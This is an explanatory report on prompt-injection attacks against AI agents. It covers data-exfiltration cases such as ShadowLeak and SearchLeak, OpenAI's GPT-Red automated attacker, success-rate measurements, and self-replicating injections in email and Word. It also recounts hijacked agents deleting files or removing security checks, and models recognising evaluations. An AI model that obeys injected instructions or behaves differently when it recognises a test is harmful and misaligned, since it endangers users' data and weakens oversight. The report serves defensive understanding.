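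A week after EchoLeak became public, the security company Radware reported a similar flaw to OpenAI. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material for reports and can search a connected Gmail account. Hidden text in one email led Deep Research to send an employee's name and address, taken from another email, to an outside server. The attack could have taken other contents of the inbox just as easily, and Radware expected it to work on other connected services, such as Google Drive and Teams.

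Early versions of ShadowLeak failed because the agent refused to comply, but the final version worked every time in repeated tests. The data left directly from OpenAI's servers, out of the employer's view, whereas in EchoLeak it left through the employee's browser, where an employer's monitoring might have caught it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. Radware's account mentions no real victims.

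A year after EchoLeak, another security company, Varonis, reported a new flaw in Copilot. *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes a flaw in Copilot's search feature for businesses. This time the untrusted content was inside a link. An employee who clicked it would open a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot would then search the employee's email, calendar and files for the attacker. The Next Web noted that filters for suspicious web addresses were unlikely to flag a link to Microsoft's own site. Emails often contain one-time security codes, so even a short leak could have helped a thief enter the victim's other accounts. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. Varonis does not report whether anyone had used it.

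The stolen data would again have left through a Microsoft service on the list of permitted sites, this time the Bing search engine. Microsoft had closed the route through Teams in 2025 but had not closed every similar route. Willison's collection includes similar gaps at other companies. Salesforce's list for its AI agent included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers were able to register it. Anthropic's office agent, Cowork, could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker could also have an account. Clever wording can't change the fixed rules of a list of permitted sites, but one careless entry is enough to let data out.

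In August 2026 researchers published a flaw in Grok, xAI's chatbot, that xAI had not yet repaired. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that a user had only to ask Grok to summarise a web page prepared by an attacker, and Grok sent the attacker the user's chat data. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, the data included the user's name, rough location, subscription plan and active chat history, and the attack worked in about 40 percent of some 20 attempts. So few attempts can't give a precise success rate, but an attacker whose page draws many visitors doesn't need every attempt to work.

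Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for security flaws, had told xAI about the attack in June and could still repeat it on 19 August. It published its findings the next day so that others could watch for signs of the attack, but left out the working attack text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions no victims, but it does mention another attack from the same week, in which Copilot revealed a password.

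Check Point, a cybersecurity company, found that a single malicious prompt could expose a ChatGPT user's messages and uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence of malicious use.

That same month, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced an optional setting for users at higher risk, meant to stop stolen data from getting out at all. Lockdown Mode restricts connections to outside services and limits or disables live web browsing, Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Users who need those features can suspend the mode for a single conversation, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*. Willison welcomed the mode when it reached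 personal accounts in June because it relies on fixed rules rather than another AI model's judgement. He also took its existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect well against a determined attacker.

Check Point then found a gap in Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page inside a conversation, and the mode's restrictions did not cover pop-up windows from that preview. An attacker could have used them to steal chat data, and in the desktop application the user would not have had to click anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and it became public in November, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The flaw was in the application around the model, so retraining the model would not have removed it. TechRadar describes what attackers could have done but mentions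 no actual thefts.

### Evidence of exploitation

Security companies found all of these flaws, and none of the reports identifies a victim. One explanation is that researchers usually find such flaws before criminals do. They have an incentive to look because software makers often pay for reports of flaws, and a security company that exposes one in a famous product gains publicity for its own products. Researchers also need to demonstrate an attack only once, on a test account, whereas criminals have to find victims whose data is worth money. Willison, who has followed these attacks since 2022, told The Economist in September 2025 that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

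The other explanation is that thieves have used such flaws and nobody noticed. An employee targeted through EchoLeak would have seen an ordinary answer and perhaps a broken picture, and ShadowLeak would have left no trace on the employer's network. Nothing would go missing either, because the thieves only copy the data. A company that later finds its documents for sale may blame a stolen password, particularly if its investigators don't examine the AI assistant.

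Both explanations predict few known victims, so the lack of them is weak evidence for either. But criminals who steal from hundreds of companies generally want to be paid, and their ransom demands would reveal the theft even if the method stayed hidden. A spy who reads a few executives' email has no reason to reveal anything, so undetected small-scale espionage is more plausible than an undetected theft from hundreds of companies.

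Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is also stronger evidence than silence would be. The stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company may have had records to search. Ravia does not explain how Microsoft reached its conclusion or how far back it looked.

Attackers do seem to manipulate AI products when the reward is immediate, as with the trading bot in Atherton's roundup. That case is much closer to criminal use than any of the demonstrations above, though the bot gave away money rather than private data. It also partly supports the second explanation, because an owner notices missing money much sooner than a copied email.

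In December 2026, a developer in China was using an AI agent with the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large cloud computing provider. After about an hour of normal use, some of his queries began to return a block of text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text included a request for the computer's login name and internet address, the agent's name and model, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions, none of which the developer's queries required.

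Alibaba Cloud said the text was a defence against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It promised to stop sending such countermeasures as prompts. This does not fully explain the incident, because the developer also got the text in reply to a single request. But the company acknowledged sending the text, and there is no sign of a criminal purpose.

The case shows that an organisation outside research was willing to send instructions to its customers' agents through a channel they had reason to trust. It is mixed evidence on whether anyone would notice such instructions. The developer spotted the text because his requests had stopped working, and he published his findings within days. If the service had returned the normal answers along with the instructions, he would have had much less reason to look. He sent none of the information himself, and nothing published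 so far shows that any agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

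## GPT-Red: how often models can be hijacked, and instructions that copy themselves

EchoLeak and the flaws that followed it show that prompt injection has worked against particular products, but not how often it works. OpenAI has tried to measure this on its own models with an automated attacker. Its announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) describes the attacker, a language model trained to find prompt injections, which OpenAI then used to make its other models more resistant. GPT-Red also found injections that make an agent copy them into its own emails and files, so an attack might be able to spread by itself.

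### How OpenAI trained the attacker

People who test models by hand find useful attacks, but they can't write nearly enough examples to train a model to resist them. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red to generate attacks using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learned at the same time by competing with each other, a method called self-play.

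In each exercise, a defender has an ordinary task, and GPT-Red controls one thing the defender will read, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the response and tries again. It earns a reward if the defender fails in a way specified beforehand. According to The Hacker News (2026), the failures OpenAI tested for included uploading a file of passwords, following fraudulent payment instructions and turning off two-factor authentication.

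The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. If it were rewarded only for resisting, it could score perfectly by ignoring every email, which would make it useless as an assistant. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red's old attacks stop earning rewards, and it has to find new ones.

In 2025, OpenAI built a simpler attacker to target the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), this attacker could test an injection in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning before choosing a final version. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

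Training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, which came out on 9 July 2026. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use it.

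### GPT-Red compared with human testers

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of an indirect prompt injection contest designed by Dziemian and colleagues. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the human testers.

These percentages are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so the share of GPT-Red's individual injections that worked could be lower than 84 percent. The announcement doesn't include the number of attempts each side made, and a program can make far more than a person. GPT-5.1 was also an easy target by July 2026, because OpenAI only began using GPT-Red's forerunners in training with GPT-5.3.

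OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working product, a vending machine in its office that was run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulated copy to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. An outsider could practise in much the same way on any product open to the public, by opening an account and attacking it.

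OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against its coding agent, Codex, in ten data-theft scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5 did when instructed to attack, and it used fewer tokens. Ten scenarios is a small sample, but the result suggests that training a model specifically to attack makes it more effective. If so, contests between people and models understate what a well-funded attacker could do, at least until defenders train against an equally good attacker.

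### The fall in failures from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's main result comes from its hardest test of direct prompt injection. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed one sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. In a direct injection, the user tries to override instructions that should have more authority, such as those of the company that built the application. In Hoffmann's example, the customer would do this by persuading the chatbot to ignore the insurer's rules. EchoLeak was an indirect injection, so the sixfold improvement doesn't apply to attacks like it.

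OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol failed on 3.77 percent of indirect injections, about 75 times the direct rate, in results OpenAI added to the model's safety documentation on 3 August. The two cheaper models in the family did slightly better, at 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna, so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack.

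Some kinds of attack can work much more often than the average suggests. An early version of GPT-Red discovered attacks that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", after the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. They worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. On GPT-5.6 Sol the rate was below 10 percent, which could still be many times the 0.05 percent average.

The tests are also partly circular, because OpenAI used attacks written by GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks and to measure its resistance. The company ran the tests in environments it had kept out of training, so the model could not have passed by memorising them. But a different attacker may attack in ways that GPT-Red does not. TechRepublic similarly says that independent tests are needed to find out how well the results carry over to other applications.

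### Measurements from other tests

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better on indirect injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that it resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent. The failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, a factor of about 18. Astra resisted 99.99 percent of direct injection attacks.

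Not all the other models released that month improved as much. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks but only 97.13 percent of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same test for both models, GPT-6 Sol failed nearly 14 times as often as Astra. A company that chooses between them on price or speed may therefore end up with agents that are easier for outsiders to hijack.

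The system card for Astra includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks from its own contests, all aimed at agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5 percent against Astra and 27.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The contests were held by April 2026, before either model was released, so nobody had designed the attacks to exploit these models' weaknesses, and new attacks might have succeeded more often.

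Attack success rates in Anthropic's results varied widely by setting, according to figures VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

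In a public challenge that Willison describes, visitors emailed an agent running on the same model, Opus 4.6, and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of their 6,000 attempts worked, although the volume of messages led Google to suspend the agent's account. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.05 percent, but they probably weren't, since many people would have tried similar ideas. The agent also had explicit rules against revealing secrets or running commands in response to an email, and many real assistants have looser instructions.

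Anthropic's later models also improved. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June 2026 system card, which tested models in coding tasks against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that change in response to failure. They succeeded 0.41 percent of the time against the new model and 2.09 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The older Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero in its coding test, so the higher figure for Opus 4.8 may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model. The card also describes Claude Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark as the best so far.

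### Which rates can be compared

Some of the published percentages are the share of individual attempts that worked, while others are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which can rise but not fall as attackers make more attempts. The percentages also cover different attackers, products and safeguards.

| Model | Attack | What the percentage measures | Attack success | Source |
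|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Indirect, by GPT-Red | Scenarios with a successful attack | 84% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct, by GPT-Red | Attempts | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, OpenAI's automated tests | Attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, OpenAI's automated tests | Attempts | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect, from Gray Swan's contests | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | OpenAI |
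| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect, from Gray Swan's contests | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Against an agent operating a screen, without safeguards | A single attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Chance of a success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |

The fairest comparisons are between two models in the same test, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in OpenAI's indirect tests or in Gray Swan's. Astra did better in both, though by different amounts. Comparing Opus 4.6's 17.8 percent with Astra's 0.21 percent is almost no help in judging whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are safer, because one test involved operating a screen and the other covered a different mixture of tasks.

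The same model can be hijacked at very different rates in different tests. In an OpenAI experiment, agents doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board containing instructions to do improper things, such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed those instructions 52 percent of the time, compared with 3.77 percent in the indirect tests. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the experiment to provoke this behaviour, so 52 percent isn't an estimate of what happens in ordinary use. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both nearly always found the board, but Astra engaged with it in only 27 percent of runs, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and never followed the instructions.

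Test scores are also hard to compare over time. OpenAI has retired two older prompt injection tests because its recent models pass them almost perfectly, so their scores can't be extended to new models. A model may also behave more carefully when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety report on two models that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as this continues.

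The same report says both GPT-6.2 models initially resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and that OpenAI adjusted them to refuse more high-risk requests. Jailbreaking is a different problem from indirect injection, but the setback shows that a new release can be less resistant than its predecessor.

### From a failure rate to actual harm

A million independent attempts would produce about 500 successes at a failure rate of 0.05 percent, about 2,100 at Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, and about 37,700 at GPT-5.6 Sol's indirect rate of 3.77 percent. An attempt here is an injection that the model reads, so these estimates don't apply to a million ordinary emails. Nobody has published how many real injections reach these models.

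Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker can try hundreds of versions in private and send only the one that works best. The final version of ShadowLeak worked every time in Radware's tests. If an attacker sent a million copies of such an injection to identical agents, nearly all might succeed, whatever the average success rate of other injections, or nearly all might fail if the provider had already trained its model to resist that injection. Two attacks with the same expected number of successes can therefore have very different outcomes, as with the shared flaw in the earlier example of 1,000 deployments.

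Opus 4.6's results on screen use show the same dependence. In about a fifth of cases, all 200 attempts failed. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 95 percent chance of getting through within 15 attempts and would almost certainly succeed within 200. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than average, which means others are easier. An attacker who can choose among targets will prefer the easy ones.

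A successful injection means only that the model did something the attacker wanted, which may not cause harm. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the chance of a breach in a real product. For harm to follow, the agent must also have access to something valuable, and other safeguards must fail to stop the action. In a theft, the data must also reach the attacker. Suppose that one in ten hijacked agents can reach valuable data, and that other safeguards block half of the thefts. Then 500 successful injections would cause 25 thefts. Both rates are invented, but a deployer has some control over the real ones, even when it can't change the model.

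The damage also depends heavily on which agents are hijacked. Twenty-five thefts from individual users' mailboxes would be serious for those users but would probably not amount to a major security incident. A single hijacked agent with administrator access to a hospital group's computers could cause one.

### Why prompt injection may never be fully solved

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, according to ContentGrip's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be solved*. Outside experts told Fortune that the risks were "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

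The main reason is that instructions and data reach the model in a single stream of text. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. An agent also has to follow some of what it reads. If a user asks it to book a hotel according to the instructions in a colleague's email, it can't ignore every instruction in emails. It has to work out which ones the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can write an email that makes this hard.

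People still use email even though some fall for scams, because filters, bank checks and caution keep losses tolerable. Prompt injection could likewise become rare enough to live with. But a successful injection is easier to reuse than a successful scam, because millions of copies of a model respond to the same text in similar ways. People vary more, so a message that deceives one person may fail on the next thousand.

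These warnings concern the model, but a product built on it can still be safe against particular harms. An agent that can't make payments can't send money to an attacker, even if an injection succeeds. TechRepublic recommends that ordinary program code check each action an agent attempts against what the user is authorised to do. Such a check can reliably enforce the user's permissions, but it can't determine whether a permitted action serves the user or an attacker.

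Willison accepts that the AI companies' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage. That is a reasonable standard when the failure rate has fallen steeply but isn't zero. The theft of a trade secret would count as irreversible, while the deletion of a folder would not if the company could restore it from a backup.

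### Instructions that copy themselves

In most of the attacks above, the attacker must deliver the injection to each victim separately. A self-replicating injection also makes the agent copy the injection into something another agent may read, such as an email or a shared file. A program that copies itself from computer to computer is called a worm. The first to spread widely on the internet was the Morris worm of 1988.

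In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit ran an experiment they called Morris II, after the Morris worm. Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested self-replicating instructions on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and an open model called LLaVA. The instructions made a model repeat its input in its output, so an email assistant that read an infected message would spread the infection in its reply. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* describes this as a laboratory demonstration. The experiment showed that the mechanism worked on the models of the time, which had much less training against injection than those of 2026.

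OpenAI used GPT-Red to find the same behaviour in newer models on 27 June 2026 and published an account on 25 September, according to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026). In one example, an agent replying to an email included the whole original message, with the injection in it. Email replies normally quote the original, so a monitor looking for unusual actions might miss this.

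In other examples, agents did damage as well as copying the attack. One deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file, and another removed a security check from the instructions for building a program. On Slack, a workplace messaging service, an agent followed a chain of messages and then reposted the injection. The Slack example used GPT-5.5, while those with email and files used experimental models based on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

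All of this happened with simulated tools, and OpenAI observed no effects outside its training and tests. The examples show only a single agent reproducing an injection. For the attack to spread, a second agent would have to read the copy, obey it and copy it again. OpenAI says it will train future models to resist self-replication specifically.

### Håkon Måløy's finding in Microsoft Word

Håkon Måløy, who writes the Norwegian blog En Klype Salt on AI and statistics, demonstrated self-replicating instructions in Copilot in Microsoft Word, which can draft a new document from existing ones. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (28 July 2026) reports that hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the new document and copy the instructions into that document, which could then spread the attack too.

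In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised. The employee asks Copilot to use it in a financial report. Copilot changes some of the company's figures and hides the attacker's instructions in the report, which the employee shares. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing happens, although the original analysis is no longer involved.

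This is a failure of integrity and doesn't require a way to send data out of the company, so the restrictions on outside connections that stop attacks like EchoLeak wouldn't prevent it. Excluding documents from outside the organisation wouldn't fully protect against it either, because after the first copy the instructions are in a document that an employee wrote.

Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. Microsoft released its first attempted fix with a new editing feature on 3 April. By 9 April, Måløy had verified that the fix blocked his original wording, but on the same day he made the attack work again with a different task, altering financial figures. On 14 July, Microsoft replaced the underlying model with GPT-5.5. A day later, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6.

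That same day, OpenAI announced GPT-Red and the improvement in GPT-5.6. The two results are compatible, because a model can resist the great majority of injections and still obey one that a patient researcher has adapted to a particular product. But Måløy's result is strong evidence that switching to a more resistant model doesn't necessarily fix the products built on it.

Måløy coordinated with Microsoft for 144 days before publishing, but the attack still worked when he published and customers had no complete remedy. He described the type of attack because he thought organisations couldn't protect themselves from a danger they didn't know about, but he didn't release the text. He advised them to treat outside documents as untrusted and to check documents before and after using Copilot on them. He doesn't report any criminal use of the attack.

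The Word attack also depends on employees to send the infected report to others and choose it as a source for the next one, because Copilot does neither. The attack therefore spreads only as fast as people share and reuse documents. An always-on agent that reads and answers email without supervision could pass on an injection within minutes.

### When a self-copying attack dies out or grows

Whether such an attack spreads depends on how many new agents each hijacked agent infects on average. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases, where they call it the reproduction number. For agents, a simple version is:

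new cases per case = agents reached × share that are vulnerable × share of those that comply

An agent is vulnerable here if it has the access needed to pass the injection on, and it complies if it follows and copies the instructions. As an invented example, suppose each hijacked agent's messages reach 40 other agents, 20 percent of those are vulnerable, and 10 percent of the vulnerable ones comply. Each hijacked agent then leads to 40 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.8 new ones on average, and the attack dies out. If the messages reach 60 agents instead, the result is 1.2, and the attack grows.

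The difference looks small at first but accumulates with each round of copying. The table begins with 100 hijacked agents.

| | 40 agents reached | 60 agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per case | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| New cases in round 5 | 33 | 249 |
| New cases in round 10 | 11 | 619 |
| New cases in round 20 | 1 | 3,834 |
| Total after 20 rounds, including the first 100 | About 495 | About 22,500 |

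How fast the instructions spread depends on how long each round takes. If employees reuse an infected document after a week on average, 20 rounds take nearly five months. If agents answer each other's emails every ten minutes, 20 rounds take three hours and 20 minutes.

A defence can stop an outbreak without stopping every injection, as long as each case leads to fewer than one new case on average. This makes the lack of a complete solution less alarming. In the example with 60 agents reached, cutting the share that comply from 10 to 5 percent lowers that average to 0.6. Halving the share that are vulnerable has the same effect, and a deployer can do that by requiring approval before agents send messages to large groups.

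The measured failure rates may not match the success rate of a spreading attack. If 20 percent of agents are vulnerable and 3.77 percent of those comply, as in the indirect tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, each hijacked agent must reach more than about 133 others for the attack to grow. At Astra's rate of 0.21 percent, it must reach about 2,400. But those rates are averages over many injections, most of which failed. A spreading attack consists of copies of an injection that has already worked at least once, so its success rate on similar agents could be much higher. It could also be lower, because the agent has to obey the attacker's instructions and reproduce them accurately, which is harder than obeying them once.

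### What the spread model leaves out

Central repairs could invalidate the epidemic model faster than anything else. Nobody can vaccinate a whole population at once, but a provider can update millions of agents on the same day. If Microsoft or OpenAI recognised the text of a spreading injection, it could block that text everywhere, and the number of agents that each infected agent goes on to infect would drop towards zero. Måløy's experience suggests that blocking known wording is much easier than repairing the underlying weakness. An attacker who noticed the block could release a new version, and each version would need to be blocked separately.

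Agents' configurations also differ. One company's assistant may be able to send email, another's may only draft it, and a third may run on a model that ignores the injection. Even if each case causes an average of 0.8 new ones overall, it may cause 1.5 within a group of companies that use the same product with loose permissions. The attack would then keep growing in that group while dying out in most other places. Differences can also protect people if the vulnerable agents mostly exchange messages with agents that aren't vulnerable.

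The formula assumes that each case reaches new agents. In practice, colleagues write to the same people repeatedly, so an attack inside a company of 300 employees soon runs out of new targets. It can then spread only through messages or documents sent to other organisations. Suppliers, accountants and law firms exchange many of these, and each may deal with hundreds of clients.

When there are few cases, chance also affects whether an attack keeps spreading. If each case causes an average of 1.2 new infections, randomly and independently, an attack that starts with a single agent has about a 69 percent chance of dying out by itself. With ten separate starting points, the chance that all ten chains die out is about 2 percent.

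Language models often rewrite what they copy. A summary might drop the hidden instructions or change them enough that they no longer work, which would slow the spread. A small change could also, by chance, get the instructions past a filter that blocked the original wording. Infected files can remain in storage after a repair, and might become active again if a company moved them to a product with weaker defences. Cleaning up would therefore mean searching old documents as well as updating the model. In Måløy's example, it would also mean finding every financial figure that Copilot had altered.

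## The Salesloft Drift breach: one AI chat tool and hundreds of companies

In August 2025, thieves used access tokens from Drift, an AI chat tool owned by the sales software maker Salesloft, to copy customer records from hundreds of companies. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and many connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept customer records and support requests. The tokens gave direct access to Drift customers' systems, so the thieves didn't have to deceive a model, as an attacker using EchoLeak would have.

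### How the thieves got the tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to investigate. According to Mandiant's findings in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download code and add a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

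SecurityWeek reported that Salesloft blamed the compromised GitHub account, not a weakness in Drift. That defence is only partly convincing, because the tokens were in Drift's cloud environment and worked from the thieves' computers. When CyberScoop covered the first findings in September 2025, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment, or why the company kept the tokens there.

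### What the thieves reached

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of the theft, which lasted from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves exported large volumes of Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google concluded that they mainly wanted credentials that could get them into other systems. On 9 August, the thieves also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.

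Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens linking their two products on 20 August. Salesloft initially said the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed the email thefts and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, so the response to the breach also left customers without the tool for 11 days.

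Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of these probably lost nothing, since the thieves tried tokens that did not work. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reports the attackers' claim to have stolen 1.5 billion records from the systems of about 760 Salesforce customers. Criminals seeking a ransom have a reason to exaggerate, but 760 is close to Google's figure. The exact number of victims is uncertain, but a theft from hundreds of companies meets the working definition of a major security incident.

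### Why one supplier's tokens open many systems

A thief with a stolen password may still need a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. A copied token avoids that check because the program received the token after the owner had completed the check. The token also works from any computer unless the customer has added restrictions. A supplier with 700 connected customers may hold 700 such tokens, and one break-in can expose them all.

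The thieves' success depended heavily on how each customer had set up Drift, as accounts from Cloudflare (2025), Sophos (2025) and Okta (*The Salesloft incident*, 2025) show. The details about Zscaler come from an interview in CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*.

| Company | Drift's access to Salesforce | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Active | Thieves copied the text of support cases |
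| Zscaler | Still active, although the company had stopped using Drift in July | Thieves copied customers' contact details, licensing information and some support cases |
| Okta | Active, but only from approved network addresses | Salesforce rejected the stolen token |
| Sophos | No direct connection | The thieves had no direct route from Drift to its Salesforce data |

Zscaler had planned to retire its token by the end of August. Its security chief, Sam Curry, said Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably those of hundreds of other customers. Such questionnaires evidently cannot replace limits on what a supplier's token can do.

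Okta sells products for managing logins, so it has a commercial interest in this lesson, but its experience is good evidence because the same thieves tried the same method on it and failed. Its restriction took considerable work to set up, and it works only if the supplier declares which addresses it uses and the receiving service can enforce the list. Drift and Salesforce met these conditions, but Okta says many other services do not. A stronger protection ties each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so a copy is useless on a thief's computer.

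### Why customers struggled to see what had left

The thief first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August and spent two days learning its layout and usage limits. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

The requests used Drift's valid credentials, so they could look like routine traffic between two approved products. Cloudflare says such traffic is difficult to log. According to Larsen and colleagues, customers had to ask Salesforce for the exact queries the thieves had run.

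The warnings also came late. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim, and Zscaler's first alert came a week after the thefts had ended.

Even companies that knew which records the thieves had copied still had to work out which secrets were in them. Customers asking for technical help sometimes paste passwords or keys into their messages. Cloudflare built tools to search the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. But a company can recognise its own tokens more easily than a customer's password for another service, so Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had sent to support as compromised. It notified them on 2 September, 16 days after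 the theft.

At least one company that lost data in the Drift breach then became a route into others. From late October, thieves used tokens from that company, Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, to enter other companies' Salesforce systems, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports that Google counted more than 200 systems that may have been affected. A member of the group said it had used secrets from the Drift theft to break into Gainsight. If that is true, cancelling Drift's tokens did not end the incident, because the stolen records contained credentials for other suppliers' systems.

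### The tampered Amazon Q extension

A month before the Drift thefts, an attacker tampered with the extension that adds Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the attack to a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public source files, and Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

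The code was supposed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) describes the aim as deleting users' files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS found that the code had not changed any customer's systems. The company cancelled the credentials and released a clean version of the extension.

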